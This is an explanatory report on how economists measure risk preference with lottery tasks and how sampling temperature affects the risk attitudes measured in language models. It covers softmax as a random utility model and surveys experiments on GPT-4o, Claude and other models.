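# Do Language Models Have Risk Preferences? Lottery Tests, Choice Noise and Sampling Temperature

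## How is risk preference measured in people?

Risk preference is how much a person likes or dislikes uncertainty about what they will get. Economists cannot observe it directly, so they offer people gambles with known odds and payoffs and use each person's choices to estimate it as a number. Researchers have recently given the same gambles to large language models and described the models as averse to risk, fond of it or indifferent to it. Economists designed these tests for people, so what those descriptions could mean for a model depends on what the tests measure in people.

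A risk attitude is a measured tendency to choose or avoid a gamble when the alternative is receiving its average payoff for certain. A risk preference is a risk attitude that belongs to the chooser and explains the choices. A test can find only a risk attitude, so even with people, further evidence is needed to show that the attitude is a preference.

### Expected value and utility

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the example of a choice between a guaranteed $40 and a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. The flip's expected value is its average payoff, weighted by probability: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = $50. A risk-neutral chooser considers only expected value, so they flip the coin. A risk-averse chooser would accept some sure amount below $50 instead of the flip, and a risk-seeking chooser would turn down a sure $50 to flip the coin.

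A person's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure amount they would value equally with the gamble. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, or the average gain the person would give up to avoid the uncertainty. Someone who values the flip at $35 has a risk premium of $15 and takes the guaranteed $40. The same person flips the coin if the guaranteed offer drops to $5, so risk aversion is a matter of degree.

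Expected utility theory is the standard explanation for why anyone would pay such a premium. It assumes that people average utilities, which are numbers for how much each outcome is worth to them, instead of dollars. If the second $50 is worth less to you than the first, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth less to you than a certain $50. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* that a woman who takes a small certain sum over a small chance of a much larger one may dislike the gamble or simply have no use for a large sum. We cannot tell which from her choice alone, and economic models often combine the two in one parameter.

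To get a number out of choices, economists assume a shape for the utility function. A very common one is constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r) when r is not 1, and u(x) = ln x when r = 1.

Here x is the payoff and r is the risk-aversion coefficient. At r = 0 utility equals money, so the chooser is risk neutral. Positive values of r mean risk aversion, and negative values mean risk seeking. *Why wait?* (2026) describes r as the percentage by which the value of one more dollar falls when resources grow by one percent. At r = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm replaces it. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) subtracts 1 from the power of x, which makes the expression approach ln x as r approaches 1. The subtraction shifts every utility by the same constant, so it changes no choice.

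The word "constant" refers to scale: multiplying every payoff by 20 does not change the ranking of the options, because it multiplies every option's utility by the same factor.

If the person choosing between the coin flip and the sure $40 has r = 0.5, utility is twice the square root of the payoff, so $100 has a utility of 20 and the flip has an average utility of 10. A sure $25 also has a utility of 10, so this person takes the $40. At an r of about 0.24, the $40 and the flip would have equal utility. Taking the $40 therefore shows only that a person's r is above about 0.24, if the formula holds. Each task below narrows the range of r from above and below.

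### One pick among six gambles

The economists Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman popularised a task that needs only one answer. Dawson (2026), in *Associations of genetic variants for educational success with risk and time preferences*, analysed a version used in a long-running English survey of older people. Respondents chose one of six gambles, each paying its low or its high amount with equal probability.

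| Gamble | Low payoff | High payoff | Expected value | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 28 | 28 | above 3.46 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 | 30 | 1.16 to 3.46 |
| 3 | 20 | 44 | 32 | 0.71 to 1.16 |
| 4 | 16 | 52 | 34 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 36 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 6 | 2 | 70 | 36 | below 0 |

Each step from gamble 1 to gamble 5 lowers the low payoff by 4 and raises the high one by 8, so expected value rises by 2 while the spread widens. The last step, from 12/60 to 2/70, widens the spread without raising expected value. Only a risk seeker would prefer 2/70 to 12/60, but a risk-neutral person is indifferent and might pick either.

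The cut-offs in the right-hand column come from asking which r would make a person indifferent between two neighbouring gambles. Take 16/52 and 12/60. The probabilities are all one half and the divisor 1−r is the same everywhere, so both cancel, and indifference requires

16^(1−r) + 52^(1−r) = 12^(1−r) + 60^(1−r).

This equation has no simple algebraic solution, but it can be solved by trial and error. At r = 0.4 the left side is 15.98 and the right side is 16.11, so the riskier gamble is better. At r = 0.6 the figures are 7.89 and 7.85, so the safer gamble is better. At r = 0.5 the powers are square roots, so the sums are 4 + 7.2111 = 11.2111 on the left and 3.4641 + 7.7460 = 11.2101 on the right. The safer gamble is better by only 0.001, so the two sides are equal at an r just below 0.5. Dawson's table gives 0.499. The same method applied to 20/44 and 16/52 gives 0.71, so someone who picks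 16/52 has an r between 0.50 and 0.71.

That inference assumes expected utility, constant relative risk aversion and a background income of zero, as Dawson states. The result is very sensitive to the last assumption. If the person thinks of the payoffs as additions to savings of 1,000, the 16 and 52 in the equation become 1,016 and 1,052, and the payoffs on the other side also rise by 1,000. The same choice then gives a cut-off of about 17 instead of 0.5. So an r from one of these tasks describes how a person treats the gamble by itself.

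### Ten pairs and a hundred boxes

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, varied the odds instead of the payoffs. Their list has ten rows, each a choice between a safe lottery paying $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff is the same for both lotteries. It starts at 1 in 10 and rises by a tenth per row, so the last row is a choice between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85. The safe lottery has the higher expected value in the first four rows (by 16 cents in the fourth) and the risky one does from the fifth on, so a risk-neutral person makes four safe choices and then switches. Under constant relative risk aversion, four safe choices imply a coefficient r between −0.15 and 0.15, and six imply one between 0.41 and 0.68.

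*A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023) argues that the number of safe choices indicates risk aversion only if the analyst assumes constant relative risk aversion, and that this assumption exaggerates how common risk aversion is. An alternative task in the same paper found little risk aversion. The objection weakens labels such as "slightly risk averse" more than it weakens a comparison between two people who completed the same list.

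In the bomb task, a person decides when to stop collecting boxes instead of choosing from a list. Crosetto and Filippin (2013) describe the task in *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods*. The screen shows 100 boxes, one of which hides a bomb, and the computer collects one box every second until the person presses stop. Each collected box is worth 20 cents, but the person gets nothing if the bomb turns out to be in one of them. Stopping after k boxes therefore gives a (100−k)/100 chance of winning 0.2k euros. A risk-neutral person stops at k = 50, which maximizes k × (100−k) and so the expected payoff. For r between 0 and 1, the best stopping point is 100(1−r)/(2−r), so a more risk-averse person collects fewer boxes.

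### What ties the answers to a person

These choices measure a person's risk preference only if they have real consequences for that person. After participants had made their choices, Holt and Laury drew one of the ten rows at random, played the lottery chosen in that row and paid out the result in cash. The participant kept the money and had one set of needs to spend it on. Researchers can also retest the same person to see whether the answers last. When Holt and Laury repeated the original low-payoff list at the end of a session, almost half of those who had faced high real stakes in between made exactly as many safe choices as before, and very few changed their total by more than one.

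Real money also makes people more cautious, at least when the stakes are high. With the small payoffs, people made about 5.2 safe choices on average. When Holt and Laury multiplied every amount by 20, the average was 4.9 with hypothetical money and 6.0 with real money. Of the 93 people who answered both versions at these stakes, 44 were more cautious with real money, 42 were equally cautious and 7 were less cautious. At 90 times the original stakes, the averages were 5.3 with hypothetical money and 7.2 with real money, though only 18 people faced that version. Six of the 18 chose the safe lottery, which paid at least $144, in every row where the risky one could pay as little as $9.

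The rise in safe choices as real stakes increase also contradicts the formula, since under constant relative risk aversion the scale of the payoffs should make no difference. The main rival, constant absolute risk aversion, predicts too large a rise. A coefficient that correctly predicts five safe choices at the low stakes predicts nine at 20 times those stakes, where people averaged six. An estimated coefficient therefore depends on the size of the payoffs used to estimate it.

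For smaller sums, hypothetical questions may work well enough. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of monetary incentives in risk preference elicitation experiments*, gave four standard tasks, including Eckel and Grossman's and Holt and Laury's, to 1,480 students, private investors and professional investors. Some received only a fixed fee, and others also received the outcome of one of their choices. Ten of the twelve comparisons (four tasks in three groups) showed no significant difference between the two payment schemes. The exceptions were on the Holt–Laury list, where students and professionals were slightly more risk averse when their choices affected their pay. The stakes were low to moderate, so the result doesn't contradict Holt and Laury's finding about large sums.

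### How far the tasks agree

People do not choose as if each had a single value of r across the three tasks. If they did, someone with r = 0.6 would pick 16/52 from the six gambles, make six safe choices on the Holt–Laury list and stop at 29 boxes in the bomb task.

Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, found that measured risk preference changes considerably with the method. They gave 1,507 adults six tasks with real payoffs. Compared with a person who maximises expected value, nobody counted as risk seeking in a task about pumping up a balloon, while 79 percent did in a task about turning over cards. The tasks also ranked people in only loosely similar orders, so different zero points cannot fully explain the disagreement. Rank correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. About 13 percent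 of participants fell on the same side of risk neutrality in all six tasks, compared with about 9 percent when the results are shuffled among participants at random.

The two most similar tasks agree only slightly better. In one sample, *Visual imagery skills and risk attitude* reports a correlation of 0.26 between the Holt–Laury list and a five-gamble Eckel–Grossman task. Crosetto and Filippin cite a study of French farmers in which the correlation was about 0.4, but the Eckel–Grossman task classed 75 percent of the farmers as risk averse, while the Holt–Laury list classed 54 percent that way.

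One explanation for the disagreement between tasks is choice noise, which is variation in a person's answers to the same question when the options haven't changed. Crosetto and Filippin looked at people who had played the bomb task five times. The correlation between rounds averaged only about 0.35, and about 30 percent of players kept all their own stopping points within ten boxes of one another. Crosetto and Filippin suggest that varying one's answer relieves boredom and has little downside, so part of the disagreement between tasks may come from asking the same person repeatedly.

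Random error is probably not the main reason that measures of risk preference disagree. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures from 579,114 respondents. Behavioural tasks were noisy. Their estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, was 0.25, against 0.61 for questionnaires that ask people how willing they are to take risks. Behavioural tasks correlated 0.20 with one another on average. But the reliability of the measures explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how well pairs of them agreed. Whether two measures were of the same kind, and whether they concerned the same area of life, mattered far more.

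People seem to have a stable risk preference, but a single lottery task measures it poorly. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave the same 1,507 people 39 measures, including self-descriptions, gambling tasks and records of habits such as smoking. The behavioural measures correlated 0.08 with one another and 0.06 with the self-descriptions. The self-descriptions, however, shared a common factor that also showed up in people's risky habits. A later analysis, *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture Individual Differences*, cites a six-month retest reliability of 0.85 for that factor, based on the 109 participants who came back.

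### How a language model answers

A language model answers one of these lists by a different process, which Buchanan and Foster (2026) describe in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. The model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It uses the text so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The software divides the logits by a number called the temperature, uses a standard formula to turn the results into probabilities that sum to one, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. If the prompt asks for only "A" or "B", the model's choice between the gambles is one such draw, and the gap between the two logits, divided by the temperature, sets the odds. Training determines the logits, and it usually happens in stages. A base model has learned only to predict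 the next token in a very large body of text, so it continues a page about lotteries the way such pages usually continue. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests, often using people's judgements of which of two answers is better, so its reply to the six gambles also depends on what its developers and their raters rewarded.

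## What does temperature do when a model chooses between gambles?

Descriptions of temperature often use the language of risk. Kelious and Okirim (2024), in *Abdelhak at SemEval-2024 Task 9*, write that temperature influences "the level of risk or surprise" in a model's choice of words, and that values near zero give more conservative answers. Anthropic's glossary for developers also uses "conservative" for low temperatures. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, use "conservativeness" for the repetitive, focused text that low temperatures produce. None of these descriptions is about gambles, but a reader could easily expect a model to take the sure $40 at a low temperature and flip the coin at a high one.

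### Improbable words and risky payoffs

In these descriptions, a risky word is an improbable one. But a gamble is risky because its payoff varies, however probable its label is as the next word. Suppose a model must answer "A" for a sure $9 or "B" for a coin flip that pays $20 or nothing, and at a temperature of 1 it answers "B" 95 percent of the time. The improbable word is then "A", the safe option. Doubling the temperature raises the share of "A" answers from 5 to 19 percent, so the model gambles less.

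Temperature changes how much a model's answers vary from one reply to the next, but not how much either option pays. A University of New Mexico teaching page describes high temperature as high variance, which is accurate for text, but economists also use variance to measure how risky a payoff is.

*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) found little support for another psychological reading of temperature, as a control on creativity. Llama 2 wrote stories at temperatures from almost 0 to 2. Stories written at higher temperatures tended to be slightly more novel and, more clearly, less coherent.

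### From logits to probabilities

The standard formula for turning logits into probabilities is the softmax. If u_i is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature, the probability of drawing token i is

P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ),

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. For any two tokens the sum cancels, so the odds between them are

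P(i) / P(j) = exp((u_i − u_j)/τ).

If the logit for "A" is 2 higher than the logit for "B", the odds in favour of "A" are about 7 to 1 at τ = 1. They rise to 55 to 1 at τ = 0.5 and fall to 2.7 to 1 at τ = 2.

As τ approaches zero, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 1. The formula would divide by zero at τ = 0, so, as Peeperkorn and colleagues note, a setting of zero means always choosing that token. As τ grows without limit, the gaps between the scaled logits shrink to zero and all tokens become equally likely, including the thousands that don't answer the question. Settings usually lie between 0 and 2.

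Changing the temperature between these limits never reverses a model's ranking of two tokens, because the token with the higher logit is always more probable. In an example from outside the study of gambles, *LLMs Contain Multitudes (2026)* found that Llama 3.3 70B's rankings of 15 countries were nearly identical at all the temperatures tried between 0 and 1.

Lowering the temperature does not make a model cautious. Eckel and Grossman's task offers six gambles, of which the 2/70 gamble is the riskiest. If that gamble's label has the highest logit, a model at temperature zero picks it every time.

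A large enough logit gap also produces the same answer nearly every time at ordinary temperatures. *Artificial Finance (2025)* asked ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek 14 questions about money, with 100 trials per model at a temperature of 0.7, and reports no variance in the models' responses to at least five of them. At that temperature, a gap of 7 logits between two answers would produce the less favoured one about once in 22,000 draws.

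### Temperature as the size of a random shock

Economists already had a use for this formula. In a random utility model, each option has a value made up of a fixed part and a random shock, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. The economist Daniel McFadden used such a model in the 1970s to explain why people who face the same options choose differently. Buchanan and Foster proved that drawing a token by softmax is equivalent to giving every token the score

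u_i + τε_i

and taking the highest. Each ε_i is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a draw below z is exp(−exp(−z)). The logit is the fixed part, and temperature multiplies the shock.

The proof starts by fixing token i's shock at some value e. Token i then beats a rival j when j's shock is below (u_i − u_j)/τ + e, and the Gumbel formula gives the probability of that. Since the shocks are independent, the product of these probabilities is the chance that token i beats every rival. Averaging this product over all values of e gives the overall probability that token i wins. Substituting t = exp(−e) reduces this average to the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, where K is the sum of exp((u_j − u_i)/τ) over all tokens j. The integral equals 1/K, which is the softmax formula with its numerator and denominator divided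 by exp(u_i/τ).

Whatever a model has learned about gambles, including any tendency to avoid them, affects its answer through the logits. Temperature then scales the shock added to them. The shock has the same distribution for the label of a sure $9 as for the label of a coin flip, so making it larger does not favour either option.

Economists have to infer the fixed part from people's choices, but a researcher can read the logits directly in an open-weight model, one whose internals are public. The equivalence is mathematical and holds for any logits, even arbitrary ones, so it is not evidence that a model's logits express a preference.

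### Why the certainty equivalent stays where it is

Suppose a model must answer with one token, either the label of a sure amount or the label of a gamble. Let g be the logit of the sure amount minus the logit of the gamble. Among valid answers, the softmax gives

P(sure) = Λ(g/τ), where Λ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Λ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at 0. When a chooser's answers vary, it is natural to call the chooser indifferent if both answers are equally likely. That happens when g/τ = 0, which requires g = 0 at any temperature τ. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that makes g zero, so it does not depend on τ. Temperature only affects how steeply P(sure) rises as the sure amount passes the certainty equivalent.

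In this example, two models choose between a sure amount and a 50 percent chance of $20, which has an expected value of $10. The first model's logit gap equals the sure amount minus 9, so its certainty equivalent is $9 and it is slightly risk averse. The second model's gap equals the sure amount minus 11, which makes it slightly risk seeking. The table gives the probability that each model takes the sure amount.

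| Certainty equivalent | τ | Sure $8 | Sure $9 | Sure $10 | Sure $11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| $9 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| $9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| $11 | 0.5 | below 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| $11 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| $11 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The two models differ in risk attitude, which shifts each of the first model's probabilities two columns to the right for the second. Raising the temperature instead flattens the probabilities around a column whose value stays the same.

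Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 doesn't change either model's certainty equivalent, but a researcher who asked only about a sure $10 could easily mistake the flattening for a change in risk attitude. The first model's share of safe answers falls from 88 to 62 percent, which looks like more willingness to take risks, while the second model's share rises from 12 to 38 percent, which looks like more caution. At every temperature, the first model still chooses the sure $10 more than half the time and the second chooses it less than half the time.

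The 50 percent point can reflect the order of the options as well as risk attitude, because many models favour whichever option comes first. If being listed first adds 2 to an option's logit, the first model reaches 50 percent at $7 when the sure amount comes first and at $11 when the gamble does. Changing the temperature doesn't move either point. Buchanan and Foster therefore present each pair in both orders and average the two logit gaps, which cancels the order effect and gives $9 again in this example.

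### What choices alone can reveal

Buchanan and Foster's own estimates rest on a similar cancellation. They assume that the value of an option is

V = μ − βR,

where μ is the expected payoff and R is the second moment, the average of the squared payoff. Spreading a payoff out while keeping its average the same raises R, so β is a risk-aversion coefficient. Its sign has the same meaning as the sign of r, but its scale is different.

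They also assume that an option's logit is κV plus a constant that all the options share. The number κ converts value into logits, so it measures how strongly the model responds to a difference in value. For two options, the probability of choosing the first is then

Λ(γ₁Δμ + γ₂ΔR), with γ₁ = κ/τ and γ₂ = −κβ/τ,

where Δμ and ΔR are the differences in expected payoff and second moment. A statistical fit to many choices estimates the two slopes, γ₁ and γ₂. The risk-aversion coefficient is −γ₂/γ₁, and both κ and τ drop out of that ratio.

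The $20 coin flip can serve as a check. Its expected payoff is 10 and its second moment is 0.5 × 400 = 200, while a sure $9 has an expected payoff of 9 and a second moment of 81. A certainty equivalent of $9 means the two are equally good, so 9 − 81β = 10 − 200β and β = 1/119, or about 0.0084. If κ is 1, the slopes are 2 and −0.0168 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.5 and −0.0042 at a temperature of 2. At both temperatures, dividing the second slope by the first and reversing the sign gives 0.0084.

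The strength of the response, κ, can be recovered from a model's choices only if the temperature τ is known, because the choices determine only the ratio κ/τ. A model with a κ of 2 at a temperature of 2 answers exactly like one with a κ of 1 at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature therefore looks the same as weakening the model's preference between the options, and it doesn't change the model's attitude to risk. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity (2026)* describes an earlier study of GPT-4o that fits this prediction. As the temperature rose, the model's choices became less concentrated on the options with the highest expected utility.

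The same temperature can therefore produce very different amounts of choice noise in different models. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models, all of which came out risk averse, and found a κ of 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 1, an extra percentage point of expected return with no change in R multiplied the odds of choosing an investment by about 4.4 in Gemma and by 1.04 in Llama. Llama's choices were as noisy as Gemma's would be at a temperature of almost 40.

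The cancellation helps only if the choices contain some noise and the analysis estimates that noise as well as the risk attitude. At temperature zero, the first model in the table refuses a sure $8 and accepts a sure $10, which shows only that its certainty equivalent lies between the two. At a very high temperature, every share is close to one half, so finding where the curve crosses 50 percent takes a great many draws. Buchanan and Foster suggest repeating the estimate at several fixed temperatures to check that β stays the same. For the open-weight models, they avoid the problem by reading the logits before temperature is applied.

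### Tasks with many possible answers

Many tests report an average answer instead of a 50 percent point, and the average does change with temperature. The table shows the average gamble number for two models choosing among the six Eckel–Grossman gambles, which are numbered from the safest (1) to the riskiest (6). One model's favourite is the safest gamble and the other's is the riskiest. Each model's logits fall by 1 with each step away from its favourite.

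| τ | Favourite is gamble 1 | Favourite is gamble 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 5.84 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 5.43 |
| 2 | 2.23 | 4.77 |
| 10 | 3.21 | 3.79 |
| no limit | 3.50 | 3.50 |

Raising the temperature makes a model choose its preferred gamble less often, so its average choice becomes riskier if it prefers the safest gamble and safer if it prefers the riskiest. As the temperature rises further, all six gambles approach equal probability and the average approaches (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 = 3.5. The preferred gamble is still the most common answer at every finite temperature, so a researcher who looked only at the most common answer would see no change.

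Something similar happens on the Holt–Laury list. At a very high temperature, a model is about equally likely to choose the safe or the risky lottery in each of the ten rows, so it makes about five safe choices on average. A risk-neutral model at a temperature near zero makes four. Noise can turn a safe choice into a risky one in those four rows and a risky choice into a safe one in the other six, so on balance it adds safe choices. If the model's logit gap equals the difference in expected value in dollars, it makes 4.3 safe choices on average at a temperature of 1, although the point in the list where it is equally likely to pick either lottery stays the same.

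In the bomb task, a model that picks every number from 0 to 100 with equal probability collects 50 boxes on average.

These midpoints correspond to different risk attitudes. An average of 3.5 among the six gambles falls on the border between the third and the fourth, where r is about 0.71. Five safe choices imply an r between 0.15 and 0.41, and 50 boxes imply an r of zero. So raising the temperature can make the same model appear more risk-averse on one task and less risk-averse on another. The next table compares the noise-free answers of two choosers with constant relative risk aversion to the average answer at a very high temperature.

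| Task | Average when very hot | r = 0.6, no noise | Apparent effect of heat | r = −0.3, no noise | Apparent effect of heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six gambles | 3.5 | gamble 4 | more cautious | gamble 6 | more cautious |
| Holt–Laury list | 5 safe choices | 6 safe choices | bolder | 3 safe choices | more cautious |
| Bomb task | 50 boxes | 29 boxes | bolder | 57 boxes | more cautious |

The chooser with r = 0.6 seems to become bolder on two tasks and slightly more cautious on the third. The risk seeker seems to become more cautious on all three. Researchers who found a "bolder" model at high temperature would therefore need to rule out this pull towards the middle before drawing any conclusions about risk.

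### Where the proof stops applying

The proof applies when the model chooses by sampling a single token from the full softmax and each option is represented by one token. Most real tests don't meet all of these conditions.

Invalid answers are the least serious problem. Softmax gives some probability to every token in the vocabulary, so a model becomes more likely to produce tokens that name neither option as the temperature rises. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on such tokens even at a temperature of 1. Dropping invalid replies is harmless when each label is a single token, because the odds between the two labels still depend only on the difference between their logits. But counting invalid replies as refusals to gamble would make the model look more risk-averse at higher temperatures.

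Longer replies can break down at high temperatures. Renze and Guven found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on a 100-question exam held steady up to a temperature of 1.0, then fell to zero by about 1.6 as its writing became incoherent. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, kept a temperature setting above zero only if at least 95 percent of replies in a first batch were valid.

The one-token condition can fail even for a label as short as "A", because several tokens may stand for it, such as a lower-case version or one with a space in front. Buchanan and Foster list seven tokens that count as "A" for Llama 3.1 and eight that count as "B", so at an extremely high temperature the valid answers would split 7 to 8 between "A" and "B" instead of evenly.

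The effect can be much larger when a model answers in its own words. Stanford NLP Group's *Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs* gives the example of a model that answers a question about the day of the week with "I don't know" 30 percent of the time and with each of the seven days 10 percent of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities before rescaling them. "I don't know" then has a weight of 0.09 and the seven days together have 0.07, so the share of "I don't know" rises from 30 to 56 percent. Similarly, if a model has many ways of accepting a gamble but only one of declining it, lowering the temperature can make a model that usually accepts the gamble usually decline it.

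Many tests also exclude the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* used a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20.

If the software applies temperature before top-p, a top-p of 0.95 removes the less favoured of two labels once the other reaches 95 percent. At a temperature of 0.6, this happens when their logits differ by about 1.77. The model with a certainty equivalent of $9 would then always take a sure amount above $10.77 and never take one below $7.23. Its 50 percent point would still be $9, but its answers would no longer follow the logistic curve, so fitting that curve could misjudge the noise. With more than two options, truncation can also change the average answer. If each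 number in the bomb task is one token, a top-k of 20 leaves only 20 possible answers, and raising the temperature cannot spread them over the whole range. Buchanan and Foster avoided truncation by setting top-p to 1.

Written reasoning is the most serious exception, because it can let temperature change the certainty equivalent itself. Temperature affects every word of the reasoning, and the final logits depend on those words. *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed* notes that temperature could alter both the intermediate assessments and the final choice in its experiments.

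For example, a model might write one of two sentences before choosing between a sure amount and the $20 coin flip. In the first, it calculates the expected value, and its certainty equivalent is then $10. In the second, it focuses on the chance of winning nothing, and its certainty equivalent is then $6. If each sentence is sampled as a single draw and the first has a logit 1 higher than the second, the model writes the second sentence 12 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 38 percent of the time at a temperature of 2. Over all replies, the sure amount that the model accepts half the time falls from $9.86 at a temperature of 0.5 to $9.29 at 1 and $8.57 at 2.

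Here the measured risk attitude does depend on temperature. The model is more risk averse at higher temperatures, but only because the less likely sentence was the pessimistic one. If that sentence had emphasized the chance of winning $20 and led to a certainty equivalent of $14, the three amounts would have been $10.14, $10.71 and $11.43. So we can't predict from the mathematics alone whether a higher temperature will make a reasoning model more or less risk averse.

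Reasoning can also change choice noise at a fixed temperature. Foster asked models to pick one of two letters with stated, unequal probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning picked the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers, but in only 46 of 3,840 when it reasoned first. The task involved no gambles, but the results show that researchers cannot predict from temperature alone how variable a reasoning model's final answers will be.

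Researchers can no longer vary the temperature of some current models. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, reports that Anthropic's developer interface rejects any value other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) also say that setting temperature, top-p or top-k can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026.

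## What happens to measured risk attitudes when temperature is changed?

If temperature only scales a random shock, raising it should make a model's answers to lottery questions vary more without changing the risk attitude behind them. The expected exceptions are tasks with many possible answers and tasks in which the model writes out its reasoning first. Several experiments since 2023 have varied temperature, usually to check another finding, and their results mostly fit this prediction.

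### Average preferences at different temperatures

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The model divided 100 points between two assets. Only one would pay out, and each was equally likely to be the one that did. A risk-neutral chooser puts every point into the asset with the higher return per point, while a risk-averse chooser splits the points to bring the two possible payoffs closer together. Each set of 25 decisions, with randomly drawn prices, gives one estimate of the risk-aversion coefficient r.

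At temperature zero, the model's pooled decisions implied an r of about 0.51. People who did the same tasks had an r of about 0.67, though they also gave extra weight to the better outcome, which works in the opposite direction. Raising the temperature to 0.5 and then to 1 did not significantly change the average estimates, but the estimates of utility curvature, which determine r, became more spread out. Invalid replies also became more common, rising to 4.7 percent at 0.5 and 9.8 percent at 1. Chen and colleagues excluded these replies, which is a small weakness because an allocation takes several tokens to write and the discarded replies may have differed from the rest.

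Hotel bookings give a similar result, although they involve no gambles. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 choices between two rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features. They calculated a model's willingness to pay for a feature by dividing the weight of that feature in its choices by the weight of price. A higher temperature should shrink both weights in the same proportion, so its effect should cancel out of the ratio, as it does in Buchanan and Foster's risk-aversion coefficient. Ten runs at a temperature of 0.7 gave estimates similar to those at zero. Single runs deviated most for Llama 3.3 70B and least for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wording had a much larger effect than temperature. When Reusens and colleagues removed one clause describing the hotel's club, the amount Llama would pay for access fell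 from about HK$1,870 to HK$860.

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, come closer to measuring risk attitudes. They estimated eight parameters in four models, including loss aversion, which is how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain. The standard deviation of the estimates stayed below 15 percent of their average at temperatures up to 0.7, but exceeded 30 percent at a temperature of 1. Yee and Koh give these figures in a brief summary and don't list the average at each temperature, so the results show how noise changed but provide little evidence about whether risk attitudes did.

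### GPT-4o and Claude on insurance claims and urns

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, made temperature the variable of interest. He measured how closely a model's choices follow subjective expected utility, which is expected utility calculated with the chooser's own beliefs about the odds. If U_i is the subjective expected utility of option i, the probability of choosing it is

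P(i) = exp(sU_i) / Σ_j exp(sU_j).

When the sensitivity s is 0, the model picks at random, and as s grows it picks the best option more reliably.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each did two tasks. In one, they chose which of several insurance claims to send to two investigators, and the outcome was how many of the two agreed that the claim deserved investigation. In the other, they chose among urns whose coloured balls paid $0, $1, $2 or $3. The model was told the full contents of some urns, but only the number of balls of one colour in others. Each question offered two to four options, and each model made about 300 choices per task at each of five temperatures. Before choosing, the model wrote a short assessment of every claim or urn. Helzner converted those assessments into numbers and used them to estimate the model's beliefs.

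| Model and task | Change in s per unit of temperature | 90% interval | Probability that s falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o's sensitivity clearly fell as temperature rose. On the urns, it was 110 at temperature 0, 107 at 0.3, 100 at 0.7, 84 at 1.0 and 52 at 1.5. Claude's estimates went up and down without a trend, but the test was too weak to rule one out. Helzner calculated that the insurance task could reliably detect only a slope steeper than about −36, which would roughly halve Claude's sensitivity between temperatures 0 and 1. A slope as steep as GPT-4o's on the same task would probably have gone unnoticed.

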